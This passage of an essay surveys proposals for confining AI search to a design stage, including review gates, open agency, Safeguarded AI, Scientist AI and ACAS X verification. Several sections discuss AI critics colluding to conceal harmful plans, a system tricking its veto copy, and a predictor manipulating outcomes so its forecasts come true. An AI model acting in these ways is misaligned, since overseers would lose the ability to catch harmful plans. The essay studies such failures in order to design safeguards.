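The technical argument is that a system learns better if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a learner has to find a boundary on a line to within one part in 1,000. It needs about 10 answers if it always asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval, but on the order of 1,000 examples if they are chosen at random. Branwen argues that choosing examples, deciding how long to compute and running experiments are all actions, so agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as more useful.

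He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate. But this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof is also only about performance, while the case for tools is about what happens when the system is wrong.

The economic prediction has held up well. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a 2012 repost of the tool argument, cited automated trading, autopilots and self-driving cars as evidence that speed and ability would turn tools into agents. Branwen later added the example of YouTube, whose engineers replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning to take account of later effects. The lead researcher said that this was YouTube's largest improvement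 from a single launch in two years, and that the new system could lead users "toward a different state". Eric Drexler reached the opposite conclusion in 2019, expecting narrow services to win.

The technical prediction has a mixed record. GPT-3 acquired a wide range of abilities by predicting a fixed body of text, without choosing its data or acting on anything. A commenter on the 2023 forum post *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged both camps "fairly wrong" because AI had become more general than the tool camp expected but, to the commenter's surprise, was still "extremely non-agentic". Companies have since trained language models with reinforcement learning and let them browse the web and run code, so that description is out of date. However, much of this agency came after the models had gained general ability.

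GPT-3 also weakened the argument for tool AI by showing that leaving out reinforcement learning does not guarantee a tool. Branwen had considered the danger of agents arising inside tools mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after training only to predict text.

Much of Branwen's evidence is compatible with separating design search from runtime control, even though he presents it as evidence against tools. Choosing training examples, adjusting the learning rate and comparing network designs all happen before release. The self-play that took the Go program AlphaGo from professional to superhuman strength also happened before release. AlphaGo explored moves absent from the human games in its data, but only in practice games, where a bad move did no harm.

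This works for Go because the rules make a perfect simulator. In Branwen's example of a robot arm learning to grip an object, random movements would almost never succeed, so the robot has to try its best movement, see what happens and improve. If no simulator is accurate enough, it has to do this with a real arm. His technical argument is a problem for the separation mainly in such cases, and in tasks where the system must gather information while it works.

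### Artefacts without an explanation

If the search does end before release and produces a fixed artefact, the release gate depends on what inspectors can learn from the artefact. Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) argues that they may learn very little. Flint uses "design" to mean building something from parts the builder understands, and "search" to mean generating candidates and keeping the one that scores best, a definition that includes training a neural network.

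He reasons as follows:

- To trust a complicated artefact in situations that nobody has tested, people need to understand how it works.
- They understand it by dividing it into parts, each with a description that is both simple and accurate. Flint calls this a "helpful story".
- Human engineers develop the parts and the descriptions together. A programmer writes some working code, then reorganises it into functions that a sentence or two can describe.
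- A search that scores only performance has no reason to do this, and most artefacts that perform well do not divide up neatly.

An artefact found by search can therefore pass every test and still give inspectors no good way to judge it. By contrast, the US aviation regulator approves a new aircraft using both flight tests and the manufacturer's account of how each subsystem works.

Flint illustrates the problem with a neural network that sorts lists of whole numbers. This is an easy case for machine learning because programmers can generate unlimited examples with perfect answers. Yet even after flawless tests, he would not use the network where one wrong answer could kill people, because some lists will always be longer than any in the tests. He would first try to take the network apart and write down what each piece does.

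Sorting, though, has a simpler safeguard that doesn't require anyone to understand the network. A few lines of code can check that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it, and that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input. If the check fails, the program can use an ordinary sorting method instead. Flint's objection applies fully only when checking an answer is about as hard as producing it, or when the system must act before its output can be checked.

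Search sometimes produces designs that people can read. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, mentions a search over neural network architectures that settled only 385 bits of information, and the result fits in one diagram. Another search, over whole learning algorithms, produced the equivalent of 16 lines of code, which the researchers understood easily. By contrast, the parameters of a trained network can contain billions of bits. Much of the difficulty that Flint attributes to search seems to come from the size of the result.

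Programmers can also restrict a search to readable artefacts. Flint discusses work by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, who trains models such as short lists of if-then rules. She argues that a finite dataset leaves many models almost equally accurate, and that at least one is probably simple enough to read. Flint finds this promising but too restrictive. He writes that nobody understands a 3D printer just by looking at it, but a good manual makes it easy to use. He concludes that researchers should look for ways to produce complex models and accurate manuals together.

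The manual is hard to score. In an example Flint gives elsewhere, people who have never heard of Newton's laws train a network to predict where the planets will be and to describe why they move. They can check its predictions against the planets' observed positions, but they can score its descriptions only for brevity and plausibility, so training will favour descriptions that sound right. This is Yudkowsky's problem again, except that the misleading explanation is about the artefact itself.

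Researchers can instead study the parts of a network after training. Flint reviews work by Chris Olah and colleagues, who found parts of image-recognition networks that detect curves, and others that combine features such as wheels and windows to detect cars. Flint admires the work but points out that years of effort had explained only small pieces of networks built just to label images.

### Systems that keep learning

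Inspection also assumes that there is a finished artefact to inspect. Byrnes doubts that the most capable systems will ever have a final version.

Byrnes argues that any generally capable system has to learn while it works, as people do. If someone introduces himself as Fred and you call him Fred a minute later, you have learned in this way. A person who could not would have severe amnesia. But learning changes how the system will behave, so a check at release covers only the system as it was then. Byrnes compares this to a newly elected president who sincerely wants to stay honest. The president can give an accountant access to every bank account and ask the accountant to report anything suspicious, but has no reliable way to control what he or she will want in a few years.

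Byrnes therefore considers learning during use bad for safety but essential for ability. He argues that it is essential because brains work this way and he finds it hard to imagine a real alternative. This is a reasonable conjecture, but it applies only to general systems, since a narrow one such as a thermostat can do its job without learning during use.

Frozen language models such as GPT-3 partly answer him. GPT-3 processes the preceding text each time it produces a word, so if Fred's name is in that text, GPT-3 can use it. In symbols, the policy is a fixed function π that gives the action

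a = π(h),

where h is everything the system has observed in the current session. The function stays the same while h grows.

Byrnes expects any substitute for learning to bring similar safety problems. This one does in one respect, because inspectors would have to consider every history the system might encounter. With only 10 possible observations at each step, there are 100 billion billion possible histories after 20 steps.

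However, a frozen policy makes it easier to find out what the system has picked up, because operators can read the history. They can also get back exactly the policy that inspectors tested by deleting the history, along with any notes the system has saved in a file to read in its next session.

Byrnes considers another safeguard, in which a saved copy of the original system can veto decisions by the later one. The later system might trick the copy, or it might have improved, in which case the copy would hold it back.

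Operators could also let the system learn in batches. They would keep it frozen for a week, train a new version on that week's experience, and use the new version only if it passed inspection. They would keep repeating this cycle, so every policy would be temporary. This works only as long as inspecting a version takes less time than the gap between versions.

### How often the plan changes

Plans raise the same timing problem. Google Maps fits Karnofsky's definition of a tool each time someone asks for a route. But if an app recalculates the route every few seconds and the driver obeys every instruction, the app is in effect choosing where the car goes. Branwen notes that so many drivers follow Google Maps that it changes the traffic, and that Google keeps adjusting the service in response to what users do. He suggests that it has become an agent, although its makers designed it as a tool.

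Simple arithmetic is enough to work out how often a system can replace its plan without making review meaningless. The calculation below uses invented figures and is an inference from the arguments above, not a published result.

Suppose a planner sets the heating for a large building, and an engineer needs 30 minutes to check each plan. On a daily cycle, the planner produces a plan at 6 p.m. for use from midnight. The engineer can finish checking it by 6:30 and still has five and a half hours to ask for another if it is bad. Checking every plan takes about 183 hours a year.

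If the planner replaced its plan every second, it would produce 86,400 plans a day, and checking them all would take 43,200 hours. The building would need 1,800 engineers at work at all times, which would take 5,400 people on eight-hour shifts.

Hiring them would not restore the gate. If a new plan arrives every T seconds, each review takes R seconds and there are n reviewers, they can keep up as long as

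R / n ≤ T.

A larger n satisfies this condition but does not shorten R. Each plan would still wait 1,800 seconds for approval while the planner produced 1,800 newer ones. Either the building runs on plans half an hour out of date, or each plan takes effect before anyone has checked it. In the second case, design search and runtime control have merged, even if the software still has separate modules called "planner" and "controller".

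Checking a sample does not help much. One engineer can check 16 plans in a shift. If one plan in 10,000 is harmful, the planner produces eight or nine harmful plans a day. The engineer has about a 0.16% chance of seeing one in that shift, and any they see will already have taken effect.

It would be more sensible to check only plans that differ noticeably from the last one a person approved, since most one-second updates change very little. If the software instead compares each plan only with the one before, a target temperature that rises by a thousandth of a degree every second will never trigger a review, even though it will be 3.6 degrees higher after an hour.

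Engineers could avoid all this by keeping to the daily cycle, but fixed plans fail when circumstances change. Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents* gives the example of booking a flight from a step-by-step script, which breaks down if the airline has changed its booking procedure. It also describes Google's Gemini Deep Research as a scripted system that writes a research plan and then carries it out, even though a late step may turn up something the plan did not allow for. In a building, a simple thermostat can correct small errors in the daily plan, such as a room that is a degree too cold, but it cannot cope with a burst pipe. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which events justify a new plan before midnight.

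With a one-second cycle, an engineer can still review the planner itself: its model of the building, its objective and its limits on the valves. These may stay the same for months, so there is plenty of time to review them. But the engineer then has to judge every plan the planner might produce, including plans for situations nobody has thought of, whereas an engineer on the daily cycle only has to judge tomorrow's plan.

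## Proposals to confine AI search to a design stage

If engineers cannot check every plan a powerful planner might produce, they can build the system so that the planner only hands over designs and other components act. Researchers have published several such proposals for advanced AI, which differ mainly in what separates the search from the outside world.

| Proposal | What searches | What checks | What acts | What keeps the searcher from acting |
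|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive AI services | Automated research and development | Tests during development | Narrow services | Limits on each service's task, resources and time |
| Open agency | AI systems that propose plans | AI critics, then people who choose | Separate systems that carry out the chosen plan | The division of roles |
| Safeguarded AI | AI that drafts models, trains controllers and looks for proofs | People audit the model, and a small program checks the proof | A certified controller with a backup | Controllers without a valid proof stay out of service |
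| Scientist AI | Training, and a component that suggests explanations | The predictor's own estimate of harm | Ordinary code around the predictor | Training that never rewards consequences |
| Foundation world models | An agent that learns and plans | Verification against the agent's learned model | The same agent | Only the verification |

### Services and open agencies

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) starts from the research and development that produces AI systems, whereas most earlier writing on superintelligence had imagined a single mind with a goal. AI research and development consists of tasks, such as collecting data and testing a network, that AI can increasingly automate. Once AI can do all of them, it can develop a new system for any job people want done. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services, and his slides on *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*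 (2019) equate automated development of services with general intelligence.

Suppose a law firm needs contracts translated from Finnish into English. An automated development process gathers contracts, trains and compares many translation systems, and delivers the best one. That system then translates the firm's contracts and has no part in building the next system. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) explains that a service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, though it may be superhuman at its one task.

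Rapid improvement also stays in the design stage, where better development tools help produce still better ones, and no single system has to rewrite itself while it runs. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that agents are one kind of useful product and are not central to this picture.

Drexler's framework leaves customers free to order an agent. An owner who wants a system to make money in any way it can, with hardly any supervision, has a strong reason to order one, and a set of narrow services is a poor substitute. Drexler described the framework as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive", so it predicts a separation between search and action more than it enforces one.

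Drexler's later open agency model is more specific about control. He proposed it for consequential tasks in which people give guidance and AI systems do the planning and the work. A city planning its flood defences might ask several models for plans and use other models to look for faults. The council would choose a plan, and separate systems would manage the construction, with no role for the model that wrote the plan.

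The main objection is that these systems could coordinate. A critic might recognise that a plan is harmful but conceal this because it has the same goal as the proposer. In an online discussion, Drexler replied that large conspiracies are fragile because any member can defect, and that developers can deliberately make AI systems different from one another.

The benefit of using several critics depends on how independent they are. Suppose each critic has a 20% chance of exposing a harmful plan. With 20 independent critics, the chance that none of them exposes it is 0.8 to the power 20, or about 1.2%. If the critics are 20 copies of one model that all respond in the same way, the chance is still 80%.

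Another critic in that discussion thought any division of the systems would either lose whatever makes general intelligence powerful or leave enough of it in one service to bring back the whole alignment problem. Drexler answered that his case against collusion does not assume weak systems. That deals with only half of the objection, because a very capable proposer could still, without colluding, write a plan whose flaws neither the critics nor the council can find. Yudkowsky had earlier raised the same worry about tools.

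Neither idea has become a funded programme with a prototype. In 2023, Drexler thought the abstract model in his 2019 report fitted the AI industry quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not foreseen. The fit is loose because one language model can now translate the Finnish contracts, summarise them and write the firm's software. Parts of the open agency model are easier to find. Developers already build systems in which one model plans and another checks, and researchers have tested some of them.

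### A proof before release

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues introduced the term "guaranteed safe AI" for designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

Dalrymple was also the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he argued that ordinary tests can reveal a problem but give little confidence about untested inputs. He wanted a guarantee that covers infinitely many starting conditions.

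His plan gave AI three jobs: helping experts write the world model and specification, training a controller that is easy to verify, and searching for a proof about that controller. People would audit the model and the specification. A checking program, simple enough for people to verify by hand, would examine the proof. Nobody would have to trust the AI that found the proof, because an invalid proof would fail the check.

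### From specification to controller

A care home might want an AI controller for the valves that mix hot and cold water for its taps. The figures below are invented and the model is much simpler than a real one, but the steps follow Dalrymple's plan.

The specification comes first. Dalrymple's example is an upper limit on the probability that a controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Here, the engineers count tap water reaching 50°C as harm and allow a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per day.

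Next, an AI system drafts the world model from plumbing drawings and sensor records, and the engineers audit it. The model works in whole degrees and one-minute steps. When the water is above the controller's target temperature, the controller closes the hot valve, and the water cools by one degree 90% of the time and warms by one degree 10% of the time. At the target, the water warms by one degree 10% of the time and otherwise stays the same.

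The training process then searches for a controller. Residents like warm water, so the best-scoring candidate has a target of 44°C. Another AI system searches for a proof that this candidate is safe and produces a danger score for every temperature. The score is 1 at 50°C, 1/9 at 49°C, 1/81 at 48°C, and so on down to the target.

The checker calculates the average score one minute later. If the water starts at 49°C, this is

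0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/81 = 1/9,

which is the score that 49°C already had. The average also stays level from every other temperature above the target. At the target itself, it rises by 0.8 times the score there. A standard theorem then says that the probability of reaching 50°C during a day is no more than the starting score plus the largest possible total rise over 1,440 minutes. If the target is g degrees below 50, this limit is

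(1 + 1,440 × 0.8) / 9^g = 1,153 / 9^g.

For a target of 44°C, g is 6 and the limit is about 1 in 461, so the release gate rejects the controller. The search continues and finds a controller with a target of 43°C. Its limit is about 1 in 4,148, and it passes.

The checker does only seven of these short sums, one for each temperature from 43°C to 49°C, even if the AI tried a million controllers and proofs. (A real neural network takes continuous measurements, so a proof would have to cover whole ranges of them, which is much harder.) The engineers install the accepted controller along with a more cautious backup, which takes over if safety checks on the main one fail. The AI systems that did the search have no connection to the valves.

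The proof concerns what the controller does, so the model's water stays within the limit whatever the trained network computes internally, even if it does some searching of its own, as Hubinger and colleagues feared.

Dalrymple also allowed a looser arrangement for cases where checking every situation in advance would take exponential computation, a problem that also limits explicit predictive control. The deployed system could include a verifier fast enough to check its actions as it runs, so some of the checking otherwise done before release would happen during operation.

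### Is the world model right?

If a worn valve made the water warm up in 30% of minutes instead of 10%, the water would probably reach 50°C within a day. As with the overpowered heating unit, the proof would still hold for the model but not for the building.

Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a survey of safety research, notes that the approach requires researchers to "solve ontology", which means deciding which things and relationships the model needs to include and connecting formal terms such as "injured" to real events. A model with no variable for valve wear cannot represent a worn valve. The specification can also omit hazards. Legionella bacteria multiply in lukewarm water, and a specification that mentions only scalding does not require the search to avoid them.

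Dalrymple replied in part that the programme would develop a general language in which experts and AI systems could build and combine models for each application, rather than write one fixed list of everything that exists. He also wanted early applications in fields where the science is settled, detailed measurements are possible and small differences in starting conditions do not cause large errors in the prediction.

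He added that operators should keep comparing incoming data with the model. In the care home, the model predicts about 6 one-degree rises an hour, but a worn valve would produce about 18. The water would then take about 27 hours on average to reach 50°C, so the backup would usually have time to take over. Monitoring helps much less with a failure that gives no warning, such as a valve that suddenly jams open.

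### The cost in performance

The care home gave up one degree of warmth to get its proof. Certifying a controller for an electricity grid might reduce its performance far more, and the grid's operator might then choose an uncertified one.

Dalrymple expected this objection and planned an experiment to answer it. Researchers would train a controller for a complex system in simulation, prove limits on its risk, and show that it beat uncertified controllers on performance and resilience. He also thought that safe systems would not need to match unrestricted AI. In his simplified model of competition between major powers, the powers could agree to use superhuman AI only inside certified systems if this use captured more than 5% of the AI's potential value and the restriction lasted less than 15 years.

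ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme before anyone had run the experiment. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now expected many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop to arrive soon anyway, and thought the selection process would more likely than not have ended with no team chosen. These were reasons to stop funding specialised AI, but they did not answer the question about performance.

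Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director by the time the revised plan came out in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that ARIA had moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for writing models and checking proofs, and that timely international agreement on releasing AI only through such gates had become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA also changed which applications it funds. In 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams would work on safety guarantees for AI in critical settings. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the chains. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page says that first-phase projects like these will run to completion, but that ARIA dropped the planned second phase for physical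 systems. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove that software and hardware are secure.

The programme has produced models and parts of a toolkit, but ARIA reports no AI controller that has gone from specification to proof to use in a physical system. The new plan keeps the central division of labour, in which AI does the hard searching and the checker stays small and trusted.

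Cybersecurity is a sensible place to try this because a program's code defines most of what the program can do, whereas a physical system such as a care home's plumbing has no complete definition. As a precedent, Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Formal verification has historically taken far more work as systems grew, and ARIA hopes AI will change this.

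Even so, AI that helps to write the specification could introduce an error that the proof checker would not detect. Ammann acknowledges that people then have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and that the programme's gains from AI still depend partly on how reliable and well aligned the AI is.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, wants to build a very capable predictor that has no goals. He and his colleagues called it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A few months later he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it, as Booth (2025) reported in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*.

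*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. The first converts text into statements about who claimed what. If a company says on its website that its new drug is safe, the training data would record that the company made this claim on a certain date. The predictor then has to explain why the company made the claim, and the drug being safe is only one possible explanation. Text in which people express goals or try to persuade becomes evidence about those people, so the predictor has less reason to imitate them.

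In the second stage, training produces a predictor Q that estimates the probability of a statement y given other information x:

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, data).

The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior, the probability someone would reach by starting with reasonable prior beliefs and updating them correctly on all the data. The predictor can answer immediately, or a component called the Explainer can suggest explanations, which the predictor weighs and averages over. The second method searches through explanations rather than actions.

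The third stage adds a scaffold, ordinary computer code that queries the predictor and decides what to do with its answers. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold gets the predictor's estimate of the probability that the answer will cause harm. It compares this with the probability of harm if it gives no answer, using log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the probability of harm is 1% without the answer and 3% with it. The log-odds rise from −4.60 to −3.48, an increase of 1.12. If the threshold is 1, the scaffold withholds the answer. If the probability of harm with the answer were 2%, the increase would be 0.70 and the scaffold would release the answer.

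### Predictions that change what they predict

A system that only predicts can still influence people, and it might learn to shape its advice so that its predictions come true. For example, a forecaster might publish the probability that a bank will fail. If it publishes 5%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it publishes 98%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 98% chance of failing. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average squared error is 0.0475 for the first and 0.0196 for the second. Training the forecaster to minimise this error would favour causing the bank run.

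Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this with a property they call consequence invariance. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the consequences of people using its answers do not feed back into training. A record of last year's bank failures does not change when the predictor makes a new forecast, so causing a failure earns no reward. Another option in the 2025 proposal is to limit the predictor to counterfactual questions. It could estimate the bank's chances if nobody read the forecast, and in this example the only accurate answer would be 5%.

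Even without the reward, training could still produce a manipulative predictor by accident. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, such a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues prove that training has only a small probability of producing one, assuming that such predictors are very rare at the start of training and that training does not happen to favour them.

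This second assumption needs evidence. If a disaster required ten underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance, its probability would be 1 in 10 billion. But one network produces all ten estimates, and a single error, such as treating a certain toxin as harmless, could make them all wrong at once. Bengio and colleagues limit their claim to hidden goals and exclude harm from honest mistakes. Such a mistake could still harm the care home's residents, and the guardrail would repeat it because it relies on the same predictor.

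The scaffold can also make the whole system an agent. If it uses the predictor to find which of 10,000 actions would make the most money and then takes that action, the system is pursuing a goal, even though the predictor is not. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not prevent this, but they reply that people could read the goal in the code and that the guardrail would check each action. However, a larger search is more likely to find an action whose danger the predictor underestimates, as with Yudkowsky's misleading descriptions. An honest predictor is therefore safer when the scaffold uses it to answer a few questions for a person than when the scaffold uses it to search through many actions.

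As of late 2026, Scientist AI is mainly a theory. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting the text must achieve but do not provide a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, proposes experiments to test them, and says that versions able to act are still being researched.

### An agent that checks itself as it learns

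A more recent proposal gives up much of the separation to deal with a changing world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes an agent that improves its world model as it gains experience. The agent also builds a simplified symbolic version of the model that a verifier can use to check plans. The agent would use this version to detect and correct departures from its specification.

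This addresses the concern that a frozen system cannot cope with anything new. In the care home, the agent could learn that the valve was wearing out and make its controller more cautious. But the same agent would learn the model, search for a plan and operate the valves, so verification would be the only check against a bad plan.

If a learned model's probabilities for the next step are wrong by at most ε, its probability for an event over T steps is wrong by at most εT. The controller that aimed for 43°C had a proven daily risk of at most 0.000241, and the allowance was 0.001. The model's errors can therefore add at most 0.000759 to the risk over 1,440 minutes, or about 1 in 1.9 million per minute. This is a worst-case calculation, and a proof tailored to the building could tolerate larger errors. Even so, a model that predicts temperatures well in ordinary use may not be accurate enough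 to certify that the risk of a rare danger is within the allowance.

The proposal is a research agenda, not a working system. It cites separate results on learning models with measurable errors, improving policies safely and turning learned representations into symbols. Even with these results combined, each change to the agent's model could invalidate the old certificate, and the agent would have to find a new one while people are using the taps.

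## Collision avoidance computed before flight

Aircraft collision avoidance is the most complete example of engineers finishing the search before release and leaving a simple controller to run. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to advise pilots who are about to fly too close to another aircraft. Computers on the ground score every possible piece of advice in millions of situations. The aircraft carries the table of scores and looks up the best advice once a second.

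ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, tells pilots how fast to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can also tell remote pilots to turn. Both are a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart. They are designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### The rules that people wrote by hand

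ACAS X is meant to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which dates from the 1970s. TCAS divides the distance to the other aircraft by the speed at which the gap is closing. Two aircraft 12,000 feet apart and closing at 600 feet per second have 20 seconds left. TCAS makes a similar calculation for altitude and alerts the pilot if the results fall below thresholds that vary with altitude. It uses further rules to choose between climbing and descending, set the strength of the manoeuvre, and change the advice if it isn't working.

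People wrote and tuned these rules over several decades. They ran the logic through simulated encounters, studied the ones that went badly, edited the rules and simulated again. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the system for the FAA. By then, nobody could explain why some of the rules were there, and engineers trying to correct one part of the logic had run into unexpected effects in other parts.

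Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed that engineers build models of sensors, pilots and aircraft from operational data, and agree on how to measure performance, instead of writing the collision avoidance rules themselves. A computer would then find the logic that performs best in those models. If the airspace or the sensors changed, engineers would update the models and run the computation again.

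### Computing the table

The computation treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices with uncertain results. The model consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a numerical penalty for each outcome. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything relevant from the past.

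Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, published a simplified open-source system called VerticalCAS, which they modelled on early versions of ACAS Xa. Its state has five parts:

| Part of the state | Range | Values in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −8,000 to 8,000 feet | 65 |
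| Own vertical speed | −6,000 to 6,000 feet per minute | 39 |
| The other aircraft's vertical speed | −6,000 to 6,000 feet per minute | 39 |
| Time until the aircraft are too close horizontally | 0 to 40 seconds | 41 |
| Previous advice | nine options | 9 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives about 36 million states. The nine actions include giving no alert, "do not climb", and "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The probabilities come from assuming that each aircraft's acceleration over the next second has a 50% chance of taking a middle value and a 25% chance of taking each of two extremes. Near-collisions are penalized, as are alerts and reversals of earlier advice, because a system that interrupts pilots too often or keeps changing its advice is hard to use.

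A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the end of the encounter. The expected cost Q of taking action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′).

Here C is the immediate cost and T is the probability of reaching the next state s′. The sum runs over all next states, and "min" picks the cheapest next action a′. (Julian and Kochenderfer use rewards instead of costs, so they take the maximum, and they count later rewards slightly less.)

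An invented example shows how the method determines when to alert the pilot. Two aircraft are at the same height and will meet in three steps unless they drift apart. At each step, the chance that they drift apart for good is 50% without an alert and 90% with one. An alert carries a penalty of 5, and a near-collision carries a penalty of 100.

| Steps left | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of alerting | Best action |
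|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 15 | Alert |
| 2 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6.5 | Alert |
| 3 | 0.5 × 6.5 = 3.25 | 5 + 0.1 × 6.5 = 5.65 | Stay silent |

The policy of waiting one step and then alerting follows from the probabilities and costs, not from a rule that someone wrote. If the designers raise the cost of an alert to 10, the best policy does not alert until the final step. Choosing the costs is therefore a safety decision, even though they look like program settings.

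For VerticalCAS, the whole calculation takes a few minutes and produces about 328 million scores, which fill 1.22 gigabytes.

### Looking up advice in flight

The aircraft are almost never exactly in one of the stored states, so ACAS X interpolates by taking a weighted average of the scores at the surrounding points. If the table has entries for 100 and 150 feet and the other aircraft is 130 feet above, the 150-foot entry gets 60% of the weight and the 100-foot entry gets 40%. ACAS X interpolates over the other measurements in the same way.

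*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) examined the version for airliners, which had 16 kinds of advice plus "clear of conflict", which means the pilot need not do anything. The computer picks the option with the best score, after some adjustments in flight for matters the table leaves out, such as the ground or coordination with the other aircraft's system. It compares a handful of numbers each second and does not simulate what might happen next, because the scores already account for that.

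Interpolation can give advice that does not have the highest score at any nearby point in the table. Suppose option A scores 6 at two neighbouring points, while B scores 10 and 0, and C scores 0 and 10. B scores highest at the first point and C at the second, but halfway between them A scores 6 while B and C each score 5. Checking every entry in the table therefore does not quite cover everything the aircraft might do.

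### Measuring performance

Engineers compare collision avoidance systems by their risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. For example, if a system prevents 95 of 100 near-collisions but its advice causes one in an encounter that would have been safe, its risk ratio is (5 + 1)/100, or 0.06.

A system that resolved 98 encounters but caused 4 new near-collisions would also have a risk ratio of 0.06, although passengers might judge the two systems differently. The ratio also excludes unnecessary alerts, which engineers have to count separately. It depends on which encounters they simulate. If slow overtaking is rare in the simulations, a fault in how the system handles it will hardly change the ratio.

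Kochenderfer and colleagues compared a simple computed logic with TCAS in simulation. The computed logic prevented a near-collision in one encounter where TCAS failed, but it failed in another where TCAS succeeded. They claimed only that the approach could match or improve on TCAS's safety with fewer false alerts, which was reasonable for a prototype. The FAA informally aimed for ACAS X to be safer than TCAS and to alert pilots more sensibly.

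### Checking the table against a proof

Because the table is fixed, people can also check its advice in every stored situation. Jeannin and colleagues did this as part of the development of ACAS X.

They began with a model of flight separate from the one used to compute the table. This model assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line and that the pilot follows the advice within a set time and with at least a set acceleration. For each kind of advice, they worked out a safe region, which contains all the positions of the other aircraft from which no near-collision could follow. They proved these regions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. They could then compare the table with the regions using only simple arithmetic at each point.

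*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, reported their first comparison. It covered 4,461,600 head-on situations in an earlier version of the table, and 44,306 of them failed the test. In 11,524 of the failures, the aircraft were already too close for any advice to help. In the other 32,782, different advice would have been provably safe.

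The later comparison covered 648,591,384,375 points, essentially the whole table. With pilots who took three seconds to respond, about 15 billion points, or 2.3%, had unsafe advice where provably safe advice existed. With pilots who responded at once, the figure was 2.4%. (A delay does not make flying safer. It also leaves fewer points where any advice is provably safe, and the comparison does not count a point as a fault if nothing would have worked.)

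The 2.3% figure does not measure how often ACAS X would fail in encounters, because the points are not equally likely to occur and many lie close together in the most dangerous areas. The comparison also assumed that the pilot would follow the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X often strengthens or reverses its advice later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to cover later advice.

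Some of the faults were real, however. In one case, the other aircraft was 4,000 feet away horizontally and 1,200 feet higher. It was descending at 3,000 feet per minute while the pilot's own aircraft climbed at the same rate, and the horizontal gap was closing at 180 feet per second. If both had continued at those rates, they would have reached the same height well before they met and passed about 1,000 feet apart. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who levelled off would gain only another 155 feet while the other aircraft came down 1,111 feet, so they would pass 67 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving those estimates.

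In 2013 the FAA appointed an independent team to check ACAS X. The team, Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, reported in *Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (2017) that it could not prove the whole system safe, because ACAS X had faults that the developers were not going to remove. Some of the table's advice reflected a trade-off between safety and alerts. The team set out instead to prove that particular areas were safe and to describe the dangers in others.

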